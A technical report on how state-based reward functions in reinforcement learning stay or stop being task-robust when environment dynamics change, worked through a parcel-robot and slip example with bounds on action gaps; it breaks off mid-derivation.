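# Robustness of state-based reward functions to changes in environment dynamics in reinforcement learning

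## State rewards, environment dynamics and two kinds of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The reward is a number that is high when something good has happened and low when something bad has. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including competitive games, robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the later stages of training large language models.

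A state-based reward function assigns a number to each state, regardless of what the agent does there or what happens next. Designers often define rewards this way, based on whether a parcel is in the office, a pole is upright or a car is off the road. Which behaviour earns the most reward depends on both the reward function and the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. If the dynamics change, a different behaviour may earn the most reward even if the reward function stays the same.

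Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare designing a reward function to writing a program whose input is the environment and whose output is the agent's behaviour. Programmers want one program to work on every input. The paper argues that reward functions often don't meet this standard, because designers have to change the reward values when the environment changes.

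### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Consider a robot that carries parcels from a mail room to an office. One route leads through a reading room, where people are trying to work. The other runs along a back hallway and is one cell longer. An MDP describes the robot's problem with five ingredients:

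- The states are the places where the robot can be: mail room, reading room, near hallway, far hallway, office, and four more cells that form a loop past the loading bay, from the near hallway round to the far one.
- The actions are to move to a neighbouring place or to wait.
- The dynamics are the probabilities P(s'|s,a), which give the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s. For now every move succeeds.
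- The reward r(s) is 1 for each step in the office, −2 for each step in the reading room and 0 everywhere else.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks reward with each step of delay. Here it is 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward that arrives after t steps multiplied by γ^t. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises this expected return. Such a policy is optimal for a particular combination of reward, dynamics and discount factor.

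The robot gets a higher return by taking the hallway. It arrives after three steps and then receives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a discounted return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. Going through the reading room gets it there one step sooner, which raises this sum to 8.1, but it incurs a discounted penalty of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on the way, leaving 6.3.

Two more quantities compare single actions. The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. The advantage is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) describes it as the gain from taking the action once before going back to the policy. Suppose π takes the hallway, and would go straight to the office from the reading room. Entering the reading room then has an advantage of 6.3 − 7.29 = −0.99. Waiting a step in the mail room has an advantage of −0.73,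 because it delays all later rewards by one step. A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage.

### Return as a count of visits

With a state-based reward there is another way to add up the return. Instead of going through the journey step by step, one can group together all the steps that the robot spends in the same place. Each visit counts for γ^t, so later visits count for less. The expected total for a state is its discounted visit frequency:

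d^π(s) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the agent is in s at step t)

and the value is then the sum, over all states, of reward times frequency:

V^π = Σ_s d^π(s) · r(s)

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define value this way in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They also prove that the frequencies add up to 1/(1−γ) under every policy, which comes to ten visits for the robot.

| State | Reward per step | Visits, hallway route | Visits, reading-room route |
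|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading room | −2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Near hallway | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Far hallway | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Office | 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| All states | | 10 | 10 |
| Return | | 7.29 | 6.3 |

So the total number of discounted visits is the same for every policy, and policies differ only in how they distribute those visits across states. *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly counts the discounted visits to each state after a given first action, and calls these counts the "successor representation". Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-function.

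Batra's matrix form separates the dynamics from the reward. Let P^π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, I the identity matrix and r the list of rewards. Then V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r. The inverse equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, and its entries are the visit frequencies from each starting state. Since the dynamics appear only in this inverse and not in r, a change in the dynamics affects the return only through the visit frequencies.

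Littman and colleagues identify a drawback of this neatness, which is that a designer who uses rewards has to express every wish as a trade-off between expected numbers of visits. "Never enter the reading room" does not naturally take that form. The penalty of 2 stands in for it, and whether the penalty keeps the agent out depends on what else the agent can gain or lose in the building.

### Three forms of reward

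Rewards can also depend on more than the state. A state-action reward r(s,a) could penalise the robot for the energy it uses whenever it drives at full speed, in any room. A transition reward r(s,a,s') could penalise it for a collision, identified by an attempt to move forward that leaves the robot where it was. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats all three forms as Markov reward functions and distinguishes them from rewards that depend on the longer history.

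The forms of reward function respond differently to a change in the dynamics. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1. The average penalty for moving forward is then 0.1 if one forward move in ten ends in a collision, and 0.5 if half of them do. The function r(s,a,s') is the same in both cases, but the expected immediate reward for moving forward changes with the dynamics. Under r(s,a) or r(s), the immediate reward stays the same, and only later states and rewards can change.

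State rewards have a further peculiarity. The robot collects r(s) whichever action it takes in s, so the term drops out of any comparison between actions, a cancellation that Batra uses to work out which state rewards make a given policy optimal. What remains of the advantage is

A^π(s,a) = γ Σ_s' [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,π(s))] · V^π(s').

In the mail room, the hallway leads to a state with value 8.1 and the reading-room door leads to one with value 7, so 0.9 × (7 − 8.1) gives the −0.99 found above. A state reward can favour one action over another only through where the two actions lead, so the ranking of actions depends entirely on the dynamics. With r(s,a), a designer could add a bonus for turning into the hallway. That preference would be more robust to changes in the dynamics, perhaps too robust, since a large enough bonus would keep the robot turning that way even after builders had walled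 off the hallway.

### Edits, and an agent that starts afresh

An edit is a change to the transition probabilities that leaves the reward function as written. It may block a route, alter a probability, as when a door begins to stick, or give an action a new effect, as when a mechanic wires a robot's motors the wrong way round and "left" turns it right. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used fairly drastic edits in their experiments in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one they moved the walls of a small maze, and in another they shrank and disabled two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant".

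*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) includes in the dynamics both what happens by itself, such as an object falling under gravity, and what the agent causes by pushing. An edit can change either. The textbook starts from a single function that gives the probability of the next state and the reward jointly, so under its convention "changing the dynamics" could also mean changing the reward. In this report, an edit leaves the reward function and the discount factor unchanged. If the states are rooms, moving the office to another room is therefore not an edit, because a different room would then have to carry the reward of 1.

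Many changes to the dynamics are harmless. Suppose the hallway door sticks, so that half of the robot's attempts to leave the mail room that way fail. The robot makes 1.82 discounted visits to the mail room instead of 1, and 6.63 to the office instead of 7.29. Discounted visits still total ten. The hallway route is still better than the reading room's 6.3, but by a smaller margin.

That comparison assumes that the agent can find its best policy again after the edit. This is an idealisation, since real training is slow and finds good policies more reliably than perfect ones. Littman and colleagues regard repeated learning in the target environment as a serious drawback that undermines the purpose of autonomous learning. But without the assumption, one cannot tell a bad reward from an out-of-date policy. In the disabled-ant example, a policy that had learned to imitate a running ant was near-optimal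 in the original body. When Fu and colleagues transferred it unchanged to the disabled body, it failed to move forward and scored −58.8. A policy trained in the disabled body on the true reward scored 315.5, so the reward was not at fault.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else without retraining the agent, it still ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the trained policy pursued another goal. A re-optimised agent, by contrast, pursues the reward as written, so any fault lies in what that reward makes optimal.

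### Task robustness and reward transfer

The new behaviour can be faulty in two ways, because we can compare it with what the designer wanted or with some other reward function.

Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate the designer's goal from the reward. Alice has a task in mind, and she writes a reward function so that Bob, a learning agent, will do it. One way to state her task is as a set of acceptable policies. The reward "realizes" the task in a given environment if all the acceptable policies are optimal there and every other policy earns strictly less. A reward that realizes the task in one environment may not realize it in another. Task robustness is the further property that a fixed reward still makes the intended behaviour optimal after the environment's dynamics change.

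Reward transfer concerns learned rewards, such as those that inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed behaviour. A learned reward transfers if an agent that optimises it after the dynamics change behaves well according to the true reward, the one behind the observed behaviour. Fu and colleagues define a strict version, in which a learned reward is "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They leave rewards that only come close to meeting this definition to future work, although in practice most results fall short of it to some degree.

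The robot example shows that one property can hold without the other. Suppose the intended behaviour is to deliver the parcel without ever entering the reading room, and the true reward is the one with the penalty of 2. The caretaker then locks a fire door in the middle of the hallway. The only quiet route left is the loop past the loading bay, which adds four steps and reduces the return for the quiet route to 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78.

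| Penalty for the reading room | Hallway, before | Reading room, before | Loop, after | Reading room, after | Best route after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true reward) | 7.29 | 6.3 | 4.78 | 6.3 | Reading room |
| 5 (learned reward) | 7.29 | 3.6 | 4.78 | 3.6 | Loop |

Suppose first that a program has learned the true reward exactly, including its penalty of 2. The learned reward then transfers perfectly under this edit to the dynamics and any other. But the re-optimised robot rolls straight through the reading room, so the reward is not task-robust.

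Suppose instead that the program has arrived at a penalty of 5. The robot's behaviour before the edit would not have corrected this value, because any penalty above 0.9 makes the hallway the best route in the original building. After the edit, the robot takes the loop, as the designer intended, but it earns a true reward of 4.78, about a quarter less than the 6.3 available. The program's reward is therefore task-robust but does not transfer.

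In experiments, the "true" reward is the function used to score the result, so even a reward that sends the robot among the readers can be called true. Fu and colleagues trained their demonstrator on a known reward function, hid that function from the learning algorithm, and then used it to score the result. The score measures agreement with the hidden function, however poorly that function describes what anyone wanted. Arithmetic cannot settle whether the mistake was the penalty of 2 or the description "never enter", because that depends on what the designer wants. If the designer, on reflection, would prefer a brief disturbance to a long detour, then the penalty was right and "never enter" was a careless description of the task.

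If the designer did mean "never", any penalty above about 3.7 repairs the reward in this building, because it keeps the robot out of the reading room both before and after the caretaker's visit. Such a repair does not always exist. Abel and colleagues prove that for some pairs of task and environment, no Markov reward function realizes the task. In Littman and colleagues' slip example, the agent chooses between a sure, brief contact with a bad state and a small risk of being stuck in one. The example shows that an edit can turn a solvable case into one that no penalty will fix.

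## How a small change in the dynamics reverses the best policy

### The slip example

Littman and colleagues describe an agent that makes a single decision. Action a1 leads through a bad state, such as colliding with a wall or bumping against a table, for one step and then on to the goal. Action a2 usually leads to the goal through a harmless state, but with probability p, the slip probability, the agent lands in a different bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. Action a1 never achieves this and a2 achieves it with probability 1 − p, so the designer prefers a2 for any p below 1.

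Now the designer has to express this wish as a state-based reward. Let the reward be 1 for reaching the goal, after which the episode ends, and −r for each step in a bad state. The discount factor γ is 0.8. Multiplying rewards by discounted visit frequencies gives the two returns:

- a1: γ² − rγ
- a2: (1 − p)γ² − prγ/(1 − γ)

The γ² appears because the goal is two steps away. Under a1 the agent spends step 1 in a bad state and incurs a discounted penalty of rγ. Under a2 it slips with probability p, and then incurs the penalty r at step 1 and at every later step. The discounted number of these visits is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) = 4.

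Subtracting the first return from the second and dividing by γ shows that a2 is better when

r · [1 − p/(1 − γ)] > pγ.

The right-hand side is positive for any p above zero. For a positive penalty, the left-hand side is positive only if p is below 1 − γ, which is 0.2 here. In that case the condition becomes

r > pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p).

| Slip probability p | a2 is best if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
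| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no penalty is enough |

The limit is 0.2 because a1 brings 0.8 discounted visits to a bad state, while a2 brings 4p on average. Once p passes 0.2, a2 brings more visits, so a heavier penalty lowers its value more than a1's. Littman and colleagues note that at p = 0.3, a2 is best only if r is below −0.48, which amounts to rewarding the agent for bumping into things. The limit is 1 − γ, so it is lower for a more patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, no penalty can make a2 best if the slip probability is above 1%.

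This impossibility depends on giving both bad states the same penalty. A designer who knew the layout could put a penalty of 1 on the bad state that a1 passes through and none on the trap, and a2 would then be best for every p below 1. But such a reward would describe which collision the agent can avoid in this particular environment rather than how bad a collision is.

### From 10% to 12%

Suppose the designer measures a slip probability of 0.10 and chooses r = 0.2, above the required 0.16. Then the floor becomes slightly more slippery.

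| | p = 0.10 | p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a1 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Return of a2 | 0.496 | 0.467 |
| Best action under the reward | a2 | a1 |
| Chance of a clean arrival with that action | 0.90 | 0 |
| Highest chance available | 0.90 | 0.88 |

After the edit, the re-optimised agent goes through the bad state every time. Its chance of reaching the goal cleanly falls from 0.90 to 0, although another policy would have achieved 0.88. The optimal policy switches at p = 1/9 (about 0.111). The chance of a clean arrival falls gradually as the slip probability rises to that point, then drops to zero. A heavier penalty would raise this threshold but not remove it. With r = 1 the switch happens at about 0.17, and no penalty can push it past 0.2.

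Re-optimising the policy causes the harm here. An agent that kept its old policy would still arrive cleanly 88% of the time, and its return would be only 0.013 lower than that of the re-optimised policy. With the disabled ant, by contrast, the old policy failed although the reward was fine.

A reversal can also be the right response to a change in the dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, while the other action has these probabilities swapped. The good state has a reward of 1 and the bad state has a reward of 0. The best action switches when p crosses one half, as it should, because the other action now reaches the good state more often. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent that can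 cross a treadmill to collect a reward of 10 or go the other way for a reward of 1. If the treadmill runs slightly faster than the agent's top speed, the best policy is to go for the smaller reward. The designer would presumably want this too, since the agent can no longer reach the larger one.

The slip example is different because the two actions lead to nearly the same reward, even though one completes the task about nine times in ten and the other never does. A small change in the dynamics can therefore reverse which one leads to more reward.

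### A fixed direction and a moving corner

The jump in the best policy has a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) uses one coordinate for each state-action pair, but for a state-based reward, one for each state is enough. The points that the agent can reach form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Return is reward times visit frequency, summed over states, so the reward defines a direction in this space, and an optimal policy is a corner that lies furthest in that direction.

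The dynamics determine the shape of the solid. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that flow into it, and that flow depends on the transition probabilities. Editing the dynamics changes these balance equations but not the direction set by the reward.

Only two coordinates matter in the slip example, visits to bad states and visits to the goal.

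| Policy | Visits to bad states | Visits to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| a2, p = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.576 |
| a2, p = 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.563 |

Policies that choose between a1 and a2 at random make up the line segment between the two points. Its slope is the number of goal visits the agent gains per extra bad visit when it switches from a2 to a1. The slope is 0.064/0.40 = 0.16 before the edit and 0.077/0.32 = 0.24 after it, which are the two thresholds from the earlier table. Under the reward, one bad visit cancels out 0.2 goal visits, so switching to a1 lowers the expected return before the edit and raises it afterwards.

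The edit moves the a2 corner by less than a tenth of a visit and leaves the a1 corner where it was. But the optimum moves from one end of the line to the other, so the agent's bad visits double from 0.40 to 0.80. The optimum is always at one end, except at exactly p = 1/9, where every point on the line is optimal. Karwowski and colleagues study the complementary case, where the solid stays fixed and the reward rotates, and find that the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle passes a critical value.

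With more states there are many more corners, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) addresses how common such reversals are. It calls two sets of dynamics exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy beats another in the first and loses to it in the second. The slip example at 0.10 and 0.12 fits this definition. The paper proves that when all policies are allowed, including those that change over time, any two sets of dynamics are exploitable unless policies rank the same under both or all policies are equally good under one of them. It extends the conclusion to large sets of policies that don't change over time.

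Such a reversal may matter little to a designer, since both policies may be ones that no trained agent would use. When the hallway door stuck in the parcel robot's building, the best route stayed the same. Changes to the best policy are rarer. Ingebrand and colleagues describe the best policy as changing smoothly or not at all over most of the range of an edit, with "sparse discontinuities". The slip example with r = 0.2 has exactly one such discontinuity.

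### The simulation lemma

A standard result seems to rule out sudden harm from small edits. The simulation lemma bounds how much the value of a policy can change when the same policy runs under slightly different dynamics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in every state and under every policy, the next-state probabilities in the two environments differ by at most ε, adding up the absolute differences. If the reward is the same in both, then

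|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

for every policy π and state s, where V̂ is the value under the changed dynamics. From this it follows that a policy which is optimal in one environment loses at most twice the bound when the agent uses it in the other.

For the slip edit, ε is 0.04, because 0.02 of probability leaves the harmless state and 0.02 arrives in the trap. The rewards run from −0.2 to 1, so the bound needs multiplying by 1.2, and it comes to 0.48. That is as large as the whole return from a1. Lobel and Parr explain why the bound is so loose: the usual proof lets the dynamics go wrong by ε again at every step, until the accumulated error exceeds the total probability there is. Their improved bound gives 0.44 here. It is the tightest possible for an arbitrary environment, but the agent in the slip example faces the altered probability only once. The actual change in the value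 of a2 is

0.8 × 0.02 × [0.8 − (−1)] = 0.029,

the discount factor times the extra slip probability times the difference in value between the harmless state and the trap.

Edits that act at every step can reduce the value far more. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, before the edit, an agent can stay forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The edit adds a small chance, at each step, of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% chance per step cuts the value from 100 to about 50.

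A small physical change to the environment can be a large change in its transition probabilities. Making a treadmill slightly faster, for example, turns crossing it from certain success into certain failure. The corresponding ε is 2, the largest possible value, so the lemma gives no useful bound. The slip edit is small both physically and in ε.

The lemma is consistent with the collapse from 0.90 to 0 because it is about return. The best return available in the slip example is the larger of 0.64 − 1.44p and 0.48. As p rises, this return falls steadily until p = 1/9 and then stays flat, without a jump. The best policy does change abruptly at that point, and the lemma doesn't limit how different the new policy may be from the old one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also distinguishes the size of an error in value, which the lemma bounds, from whether the better policy still ranks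 above the worse one, which safety depends on.

At p = 0.12, switching to a1 makes the agent fail the designer's task but slightly raises its reward. The switch adds 0.32 bad visits, which lower the reward by 0.064. It also adds 0.077 goal visits, because a1 always reaches the goal, so the net gain is 0.013. In the designer's task, any contact with a bad state is a complete failure, and reliably reaching the goal doesn't make up for it. The reward function only subtracts 0.16 for that contact, which the agent can offset by reaching the goal more often.

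### Why the change is hard to notice

The reward function's code is the same after the edit, and it still returns −0.2 for a bad state and 1 for the goal, so inspecting or testing it will reveal nothing wrong. Training still converges, but on the policy that is now optimal.

The average return falls from 0.496 to 0.480, or about 3%. Before the edit, 90% of episodes had a return of 0.64 and 10% had a return of −0.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The designer would have needed about 2,900 episodes from before the edit to estimate the old average with a standard error of half the drop. A designer who did detect the drop would probably attribute it to the more slippery floor, which is correct in a sense.

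Other common measures improve. The share of episodes that reach the goal rises from 90% to 100%, since the agent no longer risks the trap, and the return stops varying between episodes.

The share of episodes with at least one contact with a bad state rises from one in ten to all of them, so the change is obvious to anyone who counts these episodes. But counting them means measuring the task directly, separately from the reward, and a designer who trusts the reward to represent the task has no particular reason to do that.

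### A reward in an environment

Turner made a more general argument in 2019, in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. Suppose we had a reward function that took an image from the agent's camera and returned the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give it after long thought. Even this would not be enough, he argues, because the same image can come from many different situations, so it doesn't contain enough information to be graded. A black image may be harmless or not, and a picture of people dying may be real or a perfect fake.

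Therefore, nobody can tell what behavior such a reward encourages just by reading it. Turner's example is a reward for blue pixels. The agent will look at blue objects if that is the only way to get blue pixels, but if it can show itself a solid blue image forever, it will do that instead. The optimal behavior depends on what the agent's actions can bring about. Turner concludes that alignment, the agreement between what the agent pursues and what its designers want, is "a property of a reward function in an environment" and not of the reward function alone.

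A newsletter summary in the comments on the essay gives a more concrete example. We want an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and we reward it for having blue in view. This might work very well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it won't if the agent also has a brush and blue paint. The reward is the same in both rooms, but the paint is an edit that gives the agent's actions a new effect.

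Turner says his argument concerns rewards based on observations. A reward based on the positions of the original blocks would give the agent nothing for painting the wall. He adds that the problem doesn't arise when the agent observes the full state, because a theorem then guarantees that some reward function has a desirable policy as its only optimal policy. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and no randomness. Turner's stronger claim, that a good reward function may not exist, therefore doesn't directly apply to state-based rewards.

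The weaker claim does carry over. The agent in the slip example observes the full state, and with r = 0.2 the desirable policy was its only optimal one until p changed. Even if every environment is guaranteed to have a suitable reward, the same reward may not suit all of them. Whether 0.2 is a good penalty depends on the slip probability.

### Jumps at ties in language-model training

A change in the reward alone can cause the same kind of jump. If the slip probability stays at 0.10 and the penalty drops from 0.20 to 0.15, the return of a1 becomes 0.520 and that of a2 becomes 0.516, so the agent again switches to a1.

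*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses jumps of this kind with the training of large language models in mind. In that setting, a state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. The dynamics are therefore fixed by the definition of the problem, and only the reward varies in practice. The reward comes from a learned model of human preferences or from a rule such as checking the final answer.

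Xu first recalls the standard result that the optimal Q-values change continuously with the reward: if no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy also changes continuously if every state has a unique best action and still does for all nearby rewards. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best one.

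The proof constructs such a change by adding a small amount ε to the Q-value of one of the tied actions, then solving the Bellman equation for a reward function that produces the new Q-values. This reward function differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε. A policy that chooses evenly among m tied actions also changes abruptly, because (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is at least half, shifts onto a single action.

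These theorems cover exact ties, but reversing a near-tie takes only a slightly larger change in the dynamics. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that a small disturbance can change the best action only in states with a small action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up.

Xu argues that ties in reward are common in language models. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward, regardless of its length or soundness. A small extra term in the reward can then determine which is best. Xu cites Aggarwal and Welleck, who subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which a response missed the requested length. Their models kept to the length without reasoning worse. It isn't clear that this counts as a small change,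 though, since a response that misses by a thousand tokens loses 0.3, when a correct answer is worth 1.

The paper also reports an experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Xu trained two versions on identical data but slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. Their scores on safety and human-value benchmarks differed widely. A third version, trained without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed a good deal from the first. One would expect such differences near a tie, but they are weak evidence for one because they could also come from noise in training. Xu compares only single models and acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that this noise makes results vary from run to run.

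*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a change in the dynamics reverses the order of two policies, some change in the reward, under the original dynamics, reverses it as well. The converse is false, so one can't simply read Xu's theorems as theorems about edits to the dynamics. For example, if the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, two policies that each always take the same action keep their order under any dynamics, but swapping the rewards of their actions reverses it. The mechanism is still the same, however, in that a smooth change in the values can abruptly change which one is largest. With a state-based reward, an edit can usually break a tie by moving a little probability towards a better or worse next state.

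Xu's main remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), instead of always taking the best one. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Xu proves that this removes the jumps. If no reward changes by more than δ, the action probabilities in any state shift by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)) in total.

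In the slip example, the bonus removes the sudden drop in performance, but the agent does much worse in the environment for which the designer chose the penalty (p = 0.10). With α = 0.05, the agent chooses a2 58% of the time when p = 0.10 and 44% of the time when p = 0.12, so its chance of a clean arrival falls from 0.52 to 0.38. Without the bonus, that chance falls from 0.90 to 0.

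## Which changes in the dynamics leave the optimal actions in place

### The action gap as a safety margin

A change to the dynamics alters the best action in a state only if it closes the action gap there. Two steps show how large a change can be without closing a given gap.

A transition row is the list of next-state probabilities for one state and action. As in the simulation lemma, let ε be the largest total change in any row, so that the edit moves at most ε/2 of probability from some next states to others. Let V be the optimal value function before the edit and span(V) the difference between its highest and lowest values. Moving ε/2 of probability changes the expected value of the next state by at most (ε/2) · span(V), which happens when all of it moves between the best state and the worst. One step of discounting makes this γε · span(V)/2. The agent may meet altered probabilities at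 every later step as well, each time with a further factor of γ, so the total effect on any optimal Q-value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large:

|Q̂*(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ γε · span(V) / (2(1 − γ)).

The second step comes from a lemma in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021). If every Q-value changes by less than half the action gap, the best action stays the same, because even in the worst case the best action loses less than half the gap and the runner-up gains less than the other half. This reasoning works one state at a time. The best action in a state therefore survives the edit if

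action gap > γε · span(V) / (1 − γ).

In the mail room, the parcel robot's best action is to take the hallway. The second-best is to wait a step, and the gap between them is 0.73. Values in the building range from 6.56 in the most remote cell of the loop to 10 in the office. The condition holds for ε up to 0.0235, which covers a hallway door that sticks on 1.2% of attempts, but the hallway stays the best route until the door sticks on 61% of attempts.

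| Discount factor | Action gap in the mail room | span(V) | Sticking the bound allows | Sticking at which the best route changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 3.94 | 0.12% | 51% |

At a discount factor of 0.99 the guarantee is ten times weaker, although the robot's real tolerance has hardly changed. This is because the bound must hold even for an edit that alters every transition row in the most harmful direction. A sticking door alters only one row. It leaves the robot in the mail room instead of the near hallway, which at the lower discount factor means a value of 7.29 instead of 8.1, a much smaller loss than the full span of values.

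Some of the bound's strictness at a discount factor of 0.99 is justified, though. In the earlier worst case, an edit adds a small chance, at each step, of falling from a room worth 100 into a trap. If the agent could instead have settled in a second room worth 60, the bound guarantees that the first room remains the better choice for a chance of up to 0.2% per step. The second room becomes better at 0.67%, so the bound is too strict by a factor of only about three. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, namely that sharper analysis won't remove the dependence of such bounds on the horizon.

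Even at a modest discount factor, a small gap can also limit the guarantee to very small changes in the dynamics. In the slip example, where the gap is 0.016, the guarantee covers only a rise in the slip probability from 0.100 to 0.101.

### An exact test for one edit

A designer who knows the edit can do better than the bound. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, derive an exact condition for an old optimal policy to stop being optimal. Let Δ(s,a) be the amount by which action a fell short of the old policy's choice in state s, dp(s,a) the change in a's transition row, P̂(s,a) the new row and dV the change in the old policy's value function. With the reward unchanged, a now beats the old choice exactly when

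Δ(s,a) < γ · dp(s,a) · V + γ · P̂(s,a) · dV − dV(s).

The first term on the right is the direct effect of the edit on where a leads. The other two compare the change in value after taking a with the change in the value of s. An edit makes the old policy suboptimal if the inequality holds for at least one state and action.

When the hallway door sticks half the time and the discount factor is 0.9, the transition probabilities for entering the reading room don't change, and neither does the reading room's value, so the first two terms are zero. The value of the mail room falls by 0.66. This is less than Δ, which is 0.99, so taking the hallway is still optimal.

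The condition is much looser when the edit affects only actions that the old policy never takes. Then dV is zero, and an unused action becomes better only if γ · dp(s,a) · V exceeds its shortfall. The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears because the old policy never uses the altered probabilities. At a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed tolerance for such edits is 200 times the general one. Edits that make unused actions worse always leave the old policy optimal.

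Harmless edits can still combine into a harmful one, which testing them one by one would not reveal. If only the fire door in the middle of the hallway sticks half the time, the hallway's return is again 6.63, above the reading room's 6.3. If the mail-room door also sticks half the time, the hallway's return falls to 6.02, and the robot goes through the reading room.

The measure ε can also overstate the harm of an edit. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) studies an agent that estimates the dynamics from samples and then plans as if the estimate were correct. The paper proves that the agent's policy can be close to optimal even with too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. The choice of action depends on the error in the expected value of the next state, where random errors in individual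 probabilities tend to cancel out. A slippery floor or a jammed door shifts probability in a consistent direction, so a designer can't count on its effects cancelling out.

### All state rewards at once

So far the reward has been fixed. Batra sets a stricter condition and asks which changes to the dynamics leave the optimal actions in place for every reward of a given form. He calls two sets of dynamics P and P̂ equivalent for state rewards if, under every r(s), they have the same optimal actions in every state, including ties.

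For a single policy π, the state rewards that make it optimal under P are those that satisfy

(P(s,π(s)) − P(s,a)) · (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

Here P(s,a) is a transition row and (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r is the value function of π, so the inequalities hold exactly when no action has a positive advantage. They are all linear in r, so the rewards that make π optimal form a cone with flat faces. Batra uses the inequalities to compare dynamics, although one can also solve them to find a reward for a chosen policy. Changing the dynamics tilts the faces of the cone, and π remains optimal for a given reward as long as that reward stays in the cone.

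Batra's theorem is that P and P̂ are equivalent for state rewards exactly when this cone is the same under both for every deterministic policy. Equivalence implies equal cones because a policy is optimal when it picks an optimal action in every state. Conversely, if the cones are equal, the same deterministic policies are optimal for every state reward. The same actions are then optimal too, because an action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal deterministic policy picks it there.

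The cones can coincide even when the dynamics differ considerably. The table shows an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. Each entry is the probability that the next state is 1.

| Current state and action | Under P | Under P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| State 0, action b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| State 1, action a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| State 1, action b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

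Under both sets of dynamics, action b is more likely than action a to lead to state 1 from either state. If state 1 has a higher optimal value than state 0, b is the best action in both states. If it has a lower optimal value, a is best in both, and if the values are equal, the actions tie.

It remains to find the sign of d. Suppose d is positive, so that the agent always takes b. Subtracting the value equation for state 0 from the one for state 1 gives

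d = r(1) − r(0) + γ · [P(1|1,b) − P(1|0,b)] · d.

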